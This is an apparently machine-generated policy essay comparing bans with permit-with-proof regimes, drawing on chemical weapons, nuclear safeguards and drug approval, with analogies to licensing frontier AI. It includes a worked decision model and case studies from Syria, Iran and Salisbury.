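# Prohibition versus permit-with-proof regimes in nuclear, chemical and pharmaceutical governance

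## Banning by default and permitting on proof

Governments usually control dangerous technologies with one of two kinds of rule. A prohibition regime forbids an activity by default, even if the actor shows that it is safe. The usual example is the treaty against chemical weapons. A permit-with-proof regime allows an activity only after the actor supplies required evidence, or only while the actor continues to supply it. The usual example is the approval of new medicines. International checks on nuclear material, licences for power reactors, and the laws on industrial chemicals and narcotic drugs combine the two in different proportions.

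The comparison has more practical importance now that legislators and researchers borrow from these regimes for artificial intelligence (AI). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list several proposals to license frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines. They complain that the analogy has so far relied on "vague metaphors". Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, look to nuclear and chemical treaties for similar lessons. Whether a feature will transfer depends on its function in its original setting.

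### Three questions

Any regime of this sort determines what happens if nobody proves anything, who must supply the evidence, and what the evidence is about.

A firm may sell an ordinary product, such as a chair, without asking anyone, until somebody shows that it does harm. Prohibition and permit-with-proof both reverse this default, so an untested medicine and a nerve-gas shell both stay off the market. The two regimes differ in how they treat evidence. Good trial results can get the medicine approved, but the shell stays banned however well its maker documents that it is safe to store. Permission can also run alongside an activity instead of preceding it. A nuclear fuel plant operates while inspectors gather evidence about it, and a gap in that evidence leads to an objection to something already under way.

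Supplying evidence takes labour and money, but the legal force comes from the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when the evidence is insufficient. When a study is inconclusive, the product stays off the market if the company bears the burden and stays on sale if the regulator does. The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be, and a regime can be strict about one and lenient about the other.

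The evidence may concern the purpose of an activity, the location of material, or safety, and one kind cannot substitute for another. Inspectors who account for all the plutonium in spent fuel do not learn whether the reactor's cooling pumps would survive an earthquake. A toxicologist's report on a chemical does not show what the owner intends to do with it.

### The main regimes

States began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention on 13 January 1993. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and had 193 parties by July 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Article I, as given in *General Obligations* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, binds each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it owns. The Organisation for the Prohibition of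 Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. Under the OPCW's published definition, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement.

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Department of Energy, 2021) lists them as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and agree to accept safeguards, but keep an "inalienable right"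 to peaceful nuclear energy (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines safeguards as technical measures for independently verifying that a state does not divert nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. A clean result is a finding of non-diversion, meaning that declared material is still where it should be and in peaceful use. The level of assurance varies by state. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states, but for 61 others it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

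New medicines are subject to what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, which combines mandatory testing with a regulator's power to refuse the next stage of development or sale. The FDA, the European Medicines Agency and dozens of other regulators work this way. A company tests a molecule on animals and then on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in volunteers without the disease, and Phase II and III trials test safety and efficacy in patients. The company then submits the results in a large dossier, and the regulator decides. The testing and the veto reinforce each other. Firms need their trial results to win approval, so the regulator can dictate how they run the trials. Since 2004, economists and political scientists have built a formal theory of approval that starts from this link.

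### When the proof is missing

When the evidence for a medicine is insufficient, the company clearly loses. Establishing who loses under nuclear safeguards took more careful drafting. The IAEA bases its agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states on a model text, INFCIRC/153, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Paragraph 19 allows the agency's Board of Governors to report a state to the UN Security Council, even if nobody has found a bomb, when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

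The reason for this, according to the safeguards specialist John Carlson in *IAEA safeguards* (2022), is that inspectors are far more likely to find signs of weapons-related work than a finished weapon, so irrefutable proof of diversion would be an unattainable standard. The state's burden still has limits. The Board "may" report but does not have to, and it must give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. Carlson adds that the Board cannot infer diversion just from not knowing what some material was for; it needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not. The Board can therefore find against a state for lack of proof even if no one has established that the state cheated.

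In a current case, Iran refused inspectors access to its bombed nuclear sites and stopped updating its reports on nuclear material after the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Board said that Iran had not met its safeguards obligations and that the agency could not verify the status of the facilities and the material in them. Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible".

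Missing proof therefore counted against Iran legally, but it may have little practical effect. Russia and China, which hold vetoes on the Security Council, opposed the resolution, and Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reported in November that Tehran would not discuss inspections while under threat of attack. Unlike a drug company, which may not sell a drug if it cannot prove its case, a state that cannot prove its case keeps whatever uranium it had.

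### Why the forms mix

None of these regimes relies purely on prohibition or purely on permits. The chemical treaty bans the weapons but permits limited production of even the worst agents it covers. Sarin, VX and the sulfur mustards are all in Schedule 1 of the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. The treaty's schedules are lists that set how strictly states must limit, declare and allow inspection of the substances on them. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a state to make and hold Schedule 1 agents for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, up to one tonne in all. Except for small laboratory quantities, the state must declare the facility and accept inspectors there.

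Nuclear safeguards resemble permission on proof, since a state may run reactors and fuel plants as long as it keeps satisfying the inspectors. But they serve a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright for most states and leaves five with theirs. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 also allows some material to escape continuing proof, because a state may withdraw it from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine propulsion. The IAEA agrees the timing and reporting arrangements with the state, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

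Drug approval also depends on a prohibition. Selling an unapproved medicine is an offence, and companies would have less reason to pay for trials if police and customs officers did not enforce that rule.

### A model of the choice

A simple calculation shows what is at stake between the two forms. It is an illustration with invented numbers and describes no actual regime.

Suppose that a product is dangerous with probability *p*. If it is dangerous and people use it, it causes a loss *L*; if it is safe and people use it, it brings a benefit *B*. A ban yields zero, because nothing reaches use. A permit-with-proof regime applies a test that costs *c* and can err in two ways. A false pass approves something dangerous, and the test does this to a share *b* of dangerous products. A false refusal rejects something safe, and the test does this to a share *a* of safe ones. Safe products that pass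 make up a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) of the total, and dangerous products that pass make up a share *pb*. Permitting on proof beats a ban when the expected benefit from the safe ones exceeds the expected loss from the dangerous ones plus the cost of testing:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*B* > *pbL* + *c*

Suppose one product in ten is dangerous (*p* = 0.1) and the test rejects a fifth of the safe ones (*a* = 0.2). Let the benefit of a safe product be 1, the loss from a dangerous one 1,000 and the cost of testing zero. The left side is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72, and the right side is 0.1 × *b* × 1,000 = 100*b*. Permitting on proof is better than a ban only if the test passes fewer than 0.72% of dangerous products (*b* < 0.0072). A test that stopped 99% of them would not be good enough, because the expected loss would be 1.0 and the expected benefit 0.72.

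With everything else held fixed, the tolerable rate of false passes falls in proportion as the loss grows.

| Loss if dangerous (*L*) | Highest tolerable rate of false passes (*b*) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.72% |
| 10,000 | 0.072% |

Even if the test never refused a safe product, the limit at *L* = 1,000 would rise only from 0.72% to 0.9%. The cost of the test, *c*, can matter more. The limit drops to 0.22% when *c* = 0.5, and once *c* exceeds 0.72 even a perfect test is not worth running.

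When the harm is small, testing can do worse than unrestricted sale. If a test passes 5% of dangerous products, testing is again free and the other numbers stay the same, unrestricted sale does better than testing while *L* is below about 1.9, and a ban does better once *L* exceeds 144. Permission on proof does best between those values, and a more discriminating test raises the upper limit. A ban does best when the harm is large and no available test is good enough.

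Measuring a test's reliability also takes evidence. To be 95% confident that a test passes fewer than 0.72% of dangerous products, an examiner would have to run about 415 products already known to be dangerous through it, and the test would have to reject them all. Toxicologists can assemble part of such a set for liver damage, which they have studied in a great many compounds, but there are no known cases to use for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

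The inequality also helps to explain why real regimes mix the forms. If *B* is zero, the left side is also zero, and no test can justify permission, however cheap or accurate. The Chemical Weapons Convention in effect treats chemical weapons this way, giving no weight to any military advantage they might bring. But the same chemical may be very valuable in a factory or hospital. The treaty can divide a chemical's uses by purpose, banning those it counts as worthless and requiring evidence about the others. A false pass then occurs when inspectors mistake a weapons programme for ordinary industry.

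The model leaves out a good deal, beginning with evasion. It assumes that whatever the law forbids stays out of use, an assumption that failed badly with the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system, and the programme remained hidden until defectors exposed it, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Evasion does not by itself favour either form. If the same share of forbidden products reaches use under a ban as after a failed test, and testing is free, the limit on *b* does not change. The balance shifts when one form is easier to evade than the other. New medicines are hard to sell secretly, Carpenter and Ezell observe, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products from recognised providers. The case for permission is weaker in nuclear energy, because a lawful civilian programme can conceal an unlawful military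 one.

Testing can itself cause harm. A Phase I trial limits that harm because it exposes a limited group of volunteers and the investigators can stop it. If a dangerous product could cause the whole loss *L* during testing, the chance of that would count against permission just as the chance of a false pass does. In the worked example, the two chances together would have to stay below roughly 0.72%, so even a test that never passed a dangerous product could fail that condition.

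The model also leaves out learning over time, because it covers only a single decision. Drug regulators can order further trials after approval, collect reports of adverse events, change the label and withdraw the drug. These powers reduce the loss from a false pass, provided that the harm appears gradually and stops when use stops. Because a ban produces no experience of use, an overestimate of *p* may go uncorrected for a long time.

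The inequality requires an estimate of *p*. Drug reviewers can often make one, because they know most of the ways a drug can go wrong and have statistical models for them. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the same is true of frontier AI, where they see Knightian uncertainty, meaning risks to which nobody can assign a probability. The inequality is of little use there, and the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

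## How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines and checks its ban

### A ban that depends on purpose

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention tied its ban to the purpose for which somebody holds a chemical, because a list of forbidden poisons, though simpler, would have been weaker. Chemists keep inventing compounds, and many of the old ones have ordinary uses. Chlorine, which the German army released at Ypres in 1915, also disinfects drinking water.

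The OPCW's text of Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, regardless of its origin or how it is made. Every such chemical counts as a weapon, and so do its precursors (the ingredients for making it), unless the general purpose criterion exempts them. Nobody can observe the holder's intention directly, so in practice much depends on whether the types and quantities fit the stated purpose. A hospital supplier could justify holding a few grams of nitrogen mustard, an old cancer drug that is also a blister agent, by the number of patients treated with it, but could not justify ten tonnes that way.

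The definition also covers munitions and equipment specifically designed for chemical attack, so even an empty sarin shell is a chemical weapon. It excludes toxic rocket fuel because the treaty permits military uses of chemicals that do not depend on their toxicity.

In 2026 the OPCW's Director-General applied the criterion to epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog that no schedule lists. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom had told the OPCW in February that, on their analysis, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been killed with it. Laboratories have synthesised epibatidine since the 1990s in search of new painkillers, which the treaty allowed. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), it is more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The Director-General replied to the five governments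 that any toxic chemical, natural or synthetic, is a chemical weapon when somebody uses its toxicity to kill or harm people. The reply settled the substance's legal status but not who used it, though the five governments blame Russia.

### Three schedules and a fourth tier

A rule about purposes doesn't tell inspectors where to look, so the Convention includes schedules of chemicals to guide them. The schedules don't limit the ban, and a weapon made from an unlisted chemical is as illegal as one made from sarin.

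Schedule 1 comes closest to an ordinary list of banned substances. It contains warfare agents and close precursors that have little or no peaceful use. States may not use these chemicals for the industrial and agricultural purposes that the general purpose criterion would otherwise allow. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them at any time and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

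The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* also describes limits on equipment. Most production must take place at a "single small-scale facility". Reaction vessels there may hold no more than 100 litres each, and those above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. Further facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research or medicine. A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for research or medicine need not declare anything.

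The state itself approves these facilities, and the OPCW cannot veto their purpose. However, the state must describe a new facility to the OPCW 180 days before it opens and agree on inspection procedures before work begins. Inspectors then check the declared quantities through visits and on-site instruments.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals with moderate commercial use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and which plastics manufacturers now depend on. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, only producers of these chemicals declare their plants, so a factory that buys phosgene and uses it up makes no declaration. The Schedule 2 rules also cover processing and consumption.

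The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* describes a fourth tier, which has no list of chemicals. This tier covers large plants that synthesise unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", roughly single, identifiable carbon compounds. Owners could convert some of these plants to weapons work. The reporting threshold is lower if the product contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which occur in many nerve and blister agents. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

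| Chemical | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, starred entry (the incapacitant BZ) | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2A, other entries | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
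| Unscheduled, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all | 200 tonnes in all | 120 hours | 24 hours |

As commercial use increases, the thresholds rise and the inspections become shorter and less intrusive. This spares industry much trouble, but it also means the largest and most varied group of plants receives the treaty's lightest checks.

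### How a chemical joins a schedule

The Novichok nerve agents illustrate the effect of listing a chemical. Soviet chemists developed them late in the Cold War, but they were still on no schedule in March 2018, when an attacker used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after handling a discarded perfume bottle that held the agent. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK representative Chris Rampling reminded the other members that a British inquiry had found in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death. The attack broke the treaty even though the agent was unlisted, but before the listing a laboratory making Novichoks did not have to observe the Schedule 1 ceiling or declare itself as a Schedule 1 facility.

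States can change the schedules more easily than the treaty's main articles. A state proposes a change, the Director-General evaluates it, and the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends for or against it. If the Council favours the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the matter goes to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat.

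Two rival proposals reached the Conference in 2019, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and one from Russia. The Conference adopted both that November, 20 months after the Salisbury attack, and the additions took effect in June 2020. They were the first new chemicals on the schedules since the treaty entered into force. Guidance from the OPCW (2020) explained the practical consequences, including the 180 days' notice required for new facilities and for planned changes to existing ones. The purpose test had covered the agents from the start, but the verification rules were extended to them only after the Salisbury attack, more than two decades later.

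### Thiodiglycol from declaration to inspection

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes. It is also an immediate precursor of sulfur mustard, a blister agent, so it is listed in part B of Schedule 2. A hypothetical ink factory using 40 tonnes a year would exceed both the one-tonne threshold for declaration and the ten-tonne threshold for inspection, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*.

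The company reports to its own government, which sends the OPCW a declaration for the coming year at least 60 days before that year starts. A second declaration, on what the factory actually did, follows within 90 days after the year ends. Together, the declarations give the factory's address and owner, the building that houses the plant, and the plant's main activities and capacity. They also give the amounts of thiodiglycol that the site imported, consumed or exported, and the purpose, which for this factory is conversion into ink on site. If the managers decide during the year to do additional work with the chemical, the government must report the plan at least five days before the work begins.

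Governments also declare national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by country. The OPCW can therefore compare one state's reported exports of a chemical such as thiodiglycol with another's reported imports. Parties may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other, so lawful trade should appear in both countries' declarations.

The first inspection comes within a year of the first declaration. The OPCW picks the date so that the factory cannot predict it, and then gives the government at least 48 hours' notice. The inspectors check that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, that its declared quantities are right, and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to a forbidden use.

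Much of the inspection is bookkeeping. If the factory began the year with 3 tonnes in its tanks, bought 41 and used 40, about 4 tonnes should remain. If the tanks hold only 1 tonne, the managers must account for the other 3. Inspectors can follow the feed lines from the delivery bay to the reaction vessels, examine the control equipment and waste treatment, and compare what they find with the company's records. They can also take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals, since even a trace of mustard agent would be far more serious than a missing drum.

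During the first visit, the inspectors also judge how much risk the site poses, based on the toxicity of its chemicals, the amounts stored, the plant's capacity and how easily somebody could convert it to making or filling weapons. That judgment affects how often they return, up to two routine visits a year.

A successful inspection gives indirect evidence of purpose. If the records and tanks show that a factory's thiodiglycol was used to make ink, inspectors can infer that it was not used to make mustard gas. The inference is weaker once the chemical leaves the site, because a factory that sells thiodiglycol to a trader need only describe the type of customer and, if possible, the type of final product. Routine inspections also do not cover undeclared factories.

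### Secrets and sampling

Chemical companies accepted these visits partly because the rules limit what anyone learns from them. On request, other governments can obtain the ink factory's name, address and main activities, and the name of the scheduled chemical, but this procedure does not give them its capacity, quantities or purposes. Producers of Schedule 3 chemicals report their output only in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Inspectors may look at the outside of a reaction vessel, which reveals less about a process than the inside would. At plants that make unscheduled chemicals, the government may also manage access, for example by covering equipment unrelated to the inspection.

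For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, inspectors see records only if they and the government agree that the records would help. Samples leave the site only if the government consents. Sampling is rare in any case. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections but only six sampling and analysis missions for 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). Inspectors therefore rely mostly on documents and on what they notice as they walk around the site.

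The OPCW completed all 200 inspections, in 39 countries. They covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 plants that make unscheduled chemicals. It plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, the annual target that it abandoned during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that rising travel costs and worsening security might prevent the OPCW from completing the 210 planned for that year. Members' late payments add to the difficulty.

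The treaty also caps the combined number of inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants. The cap is three plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections a year. The limit of 20 applies from 340 sites upwards, so inspectors could visit no more than 2% of the sites in a country with 1,000. At that rate, they would inspect a given plant once every 50 years on average. Random selection still provides some deterrence because owners do not know which plant will be inspected next, but an owner who conceals violations carefully might accept the risk.

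### Inspections on demand

Routine inspections cover sites that governments have declared. For other sites, the negotiators devised the challenge inspection, which lets one party demand that another open any site to inspection at short notice. The inspected state has no right to refuse. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, requires the OPCW to give that state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at an entry point such as an airport.

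The Executive Council can block a requested inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the Council is divided or does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. In most international bodies, by contrast, an accused state's allies can block action just by preventing a majority in favor of it.

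After the inspectors arrive, the host has up to 36 hours to bring them to the perimeter of the site, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". If it refuses full access, it must try to satisfy the inspectors another way. This places much of the burden of proof on the accused state. Unlike the nuclear safeguards rule, however, Article IX does not allow missing proof alone to justify a report to the Security Council. The inspectors report how well the host cooperated, and the Executive Council must then decide whether a violation occurred.

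The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state has requested a challenge inspection since 1997. No state has requested a formal investigation of alleged use either, which is the treaty's separate procedure for suspected attacks. States have preferred ad hoc arrangements, and OPCW teams have gone to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom in connection with the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals.

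The attack on Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018 gave governments an obvious occasion to request a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020) reports in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder onto a residential building, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500. But the procedure was untried, and a request would have entered what Greengarden calls "uncharted territory". The accusing government would have had to name a place to inspect, and would have risked public embarrassment if the team found nothing there. A request was even less attractive because OPCW missions were already working in Syria under other mandates.

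Preparations for such missions have decayed through disuse. The OPCW trains inspectors for them every year, but by May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not designated an entry point for inspection teams and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies. A further 20 had given incomplete or no information about visas. A team cannot arrive on twelve hours' notice if its aircraft has no clearance to land.

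States do use the gentler steps in Article IX. Any party may ask another for clarification through the Council and expect an answer within ten days. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania used this right to question Sudan about alleged chemical attacks in its civil war. The OPCW's staff cannot open such a case because they have no authority to act on their own initiative.

### What Syria declared and what it hid

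By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that parties had declared, which is the treaty's largest achievement. The treaty allowed at most 15 years, until April 2012, but the United States destroyed its last declared weapons 11 years after that. Some older weapons remain, including about 25,000 of the 174,417 declared items that Japanese forces abandoned in China, which still awaited destruction at the end of January 2026.

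Syria shows why the word "declared" matters. Its government joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Ghouta district outside Damascus. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), it gave up its weapons under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid American and allied air strikes. The declared stockpile was gone within about a year.

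The OPCW's experts repeatedly told member states that Syria's declaration was neither accurate nor complete. From 2014 they compiled a list of discrepancies that eventually reached 26 issues, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might have kept. In April 2020, the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks on Ltamenah in 2017. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) pointed out that the government had either kept some sarin back in 2013 or started making it again. The Conference suspended some of Syria's rights as a member in April 2021, but this did not recover the missing weapons.

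The OPCW set up an investigation team in 2018 to identify attackers, but the team could not enter Syria until February 2025. It worked from outside the country to a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the proof a criminal court requires. By January 2026 the team had access to Syrian territory and documents, and in its fifth report that month it attributed a 2016 chlorine-cylinder attack on Kafr Zeita to a helicopter controlled by the Tiger Forces, a Syrian air force unit.

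Inspectors gained proper access only when the government of Bashar al-Assad fell on 8 December 2024. The new authorities let OPCW teams visit suspected sites and interview people who had worked on the weapons. In January 2026 they handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. By March the OPCW estimated that over 100 sites might have been involved in the programme. It had visited 20 of them, and 19 of the 26 issues remained open.

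The inspectors' work remained difficult even with the new Syrian authorities' cooperation. In August 2025, former officials told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and inspectors asked the new authorities to leave them in place. Security problems delayed the visit until late January 2026, by which time the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials reported that someone had removed them on 24 December and destroyed them at a local scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that might have come from them. Any evidence the cylinders could have provided about past attacks was probably lost.

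In May 2026 a team searching undeclared locations in northern and central Syria found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria then began destroying them. In September the OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Syrian authorities were also preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the chemical weapons programme, according to CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

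The OPCW verified the destruction of what Syria had declared but said for a decade that the declaration was defective, so this was not a false pass. Inspectors could expose a lie by comparing documents, samples and interviews, but to find the bombs they needed to enter places that the government did not want them to see. The treaty gave members a way to demand that access, but they never used it. Nobody can know whether they were right to doubt that it would work on a government prepared to gas its own towns.

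### Tear gas and fentanyl

The treaty also provides weak checks on riot control agents, which it defines as unscheduled chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use these agents, including the common tear gas CS, against rioters, but soldiers may not use them as a method of warfare. States must declare which agents they hold but need not accept routine inspections of their stocks, so the OPCW cannot verify that only police use them.

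The war in Ukraine has exposed this gap. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW made three technical assistance visits and reported on them in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. Each time, two laboratories working separately identified CS in grenade and soil samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected along the front line. The OPCW's experts checked that the chain of custody was intact. They did not name a culprit, because Ukraine had asked them only to identify the chemicals. The UK's representative, Rampling, accuses Russia of using toxic chemicals all along the front, while Russia and Ukraine accuse each other.

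Routine inspection of police stores would close only part of this gap. Police forces use tear gas lawfully, so a missing crate of grenades might have been used at a demonstration or in combat. Under the treaty, the types and quantities of most chemicals indicate their purpose. But police and soldiers would use the same type of tear gas, in quantities that can be similar, so evidence of its use in war has to come from the battlefield.

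Article II permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the word "including" could be read as allowing police to use toxic chemicals other than riot control agents. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, and more than 120 hostages died. The OPCW's scientific advisers later concluded that chemicals acting on the central nervous system do not qualify as riot control agents, because their effects go beyond temporary irritation and can include serious, lasting harm.

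On 1 December 2021 the Conference decided that the aerosolised use of such chemicals for law enforcement is inconsistent with the treaty. The decision narrows the exception but adds no inspections. Hospitals need fentanyl, so a ban on possession would have made no sense. The OPCW warns that new technology is making synthetic opioids faster, easier and cheaper to produce. A general purpose criterion can cover every new chemical, but someone still has to decide which purposes are permitted. In this case the decision came 19 years after the theatre siege.

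### The same ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses nearly the same test. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site summarises it as banning biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectors, schedules or legally binding routine declarations. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

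The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, ran much of the work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist who left in 1989, was the first of the defectors who exposed the programme. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

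The two bans have similar definitions and only one has an inspectorate, but the difference in their results may also come from the weapons themselves. Troops with masks and suits can survive a gas attack and go on fighting, and a change of wind can carry the gas back to the attackers. By the 1980s the major powers had better ways to destroy a target. Before any international inspectorate existed, they had already begun to give up their chemical weapons. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, and Washington and Moscow agreed to deep cuts in 1990.

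The history of biological weapons also suggests that how much a government values a weapon predicts its behaviour better than whether anyone is checking. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and the United States destroyed its stocks without international inspectors. Soviet leaders thought the weapons worth having and violated the treaty that followed.

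The effect of industry support is harder to separate from that of inspection, because industry helped to make inspection possible. The main American chemical trade association worked with negotiators on the reporting and inspection rules and backed US ratification in 1997. Its members earned little from weapons and had a reputation to protect. Biological inspections never had comparable industry support. When the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, one of its stated objections was that the protocol could expose companies' confidential information. Some of the apparent effect of chemical inspections may therefore be due to the support of an industry that had little to lose from them.

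Goodwill alone could not assure a government destroying thousands of tonnes of nerve agent that its rivals were doing the same, so OPCW inspectors watched the destruction on each side. Inspections also make it difficult to use a large commercial plant for weapons over many years, because its deliveries, waste and employees could reveal the work. Small quantities are much easier to hide. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017, less than six months before the Novichok attack in Salisbury. If the British findings are right, Russia passed every check on tens of thousands of tonnes while keeping enough of an undeclared agent for an assassination.

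The record of industry inspections does not show how much they deter cheating. Inspections would produce clean results whether they deterred cheating or hardly any government wanted to cheat. The informative cases are governments that wanted chemical weapons and had inspectors in the country. Syria's government was one such case. It surrendered its declared stockpile under threat of air strikes and hid other weapons until it fell.

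## How nuclear safeguards show that material has not been diverted

Nuclear inspectors can mostly track material without judging motives, whereas chemical inspectors have to work out why a factory wants its solvent. A nuclear weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither can be mined. A state must either enrich uranium in a specialised plant, or irradiate it in a reactor and then separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Instruments can identify both materials by their radiation. Some proposals for AI treat advanced computer chips as a comparable ingredient because they are scarce and countable.

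The proof that safeguards require resembles an audit, in which the state supplies figures for its nuclear material and the IAEA checks them. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities for weapons or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors who establish that somebody has removed plutonium need not also show that it went into a bomb. But as Carlson pointed out, an unexplained gap in the figures does not establish diversion by itself.

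### What the state has to supply

A non-nuclear-weapon state accepts these duties in a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on INFCIRC/153. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, including any that the state has failed to declare. The full procedures apply once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. They do not apply to mines and ore mills, but the state must still report most exports and imports of uranium concentrate.

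The state runs an accounting system that divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas". An area may be a whole reactor or one part of a factory, as long as the operator can measure everything that crosses its boundary. Operators record every batch they receive, ship, use up or discard. Usually once a year, they also measure what is physically there. The national authority sends the results to the IAEA.

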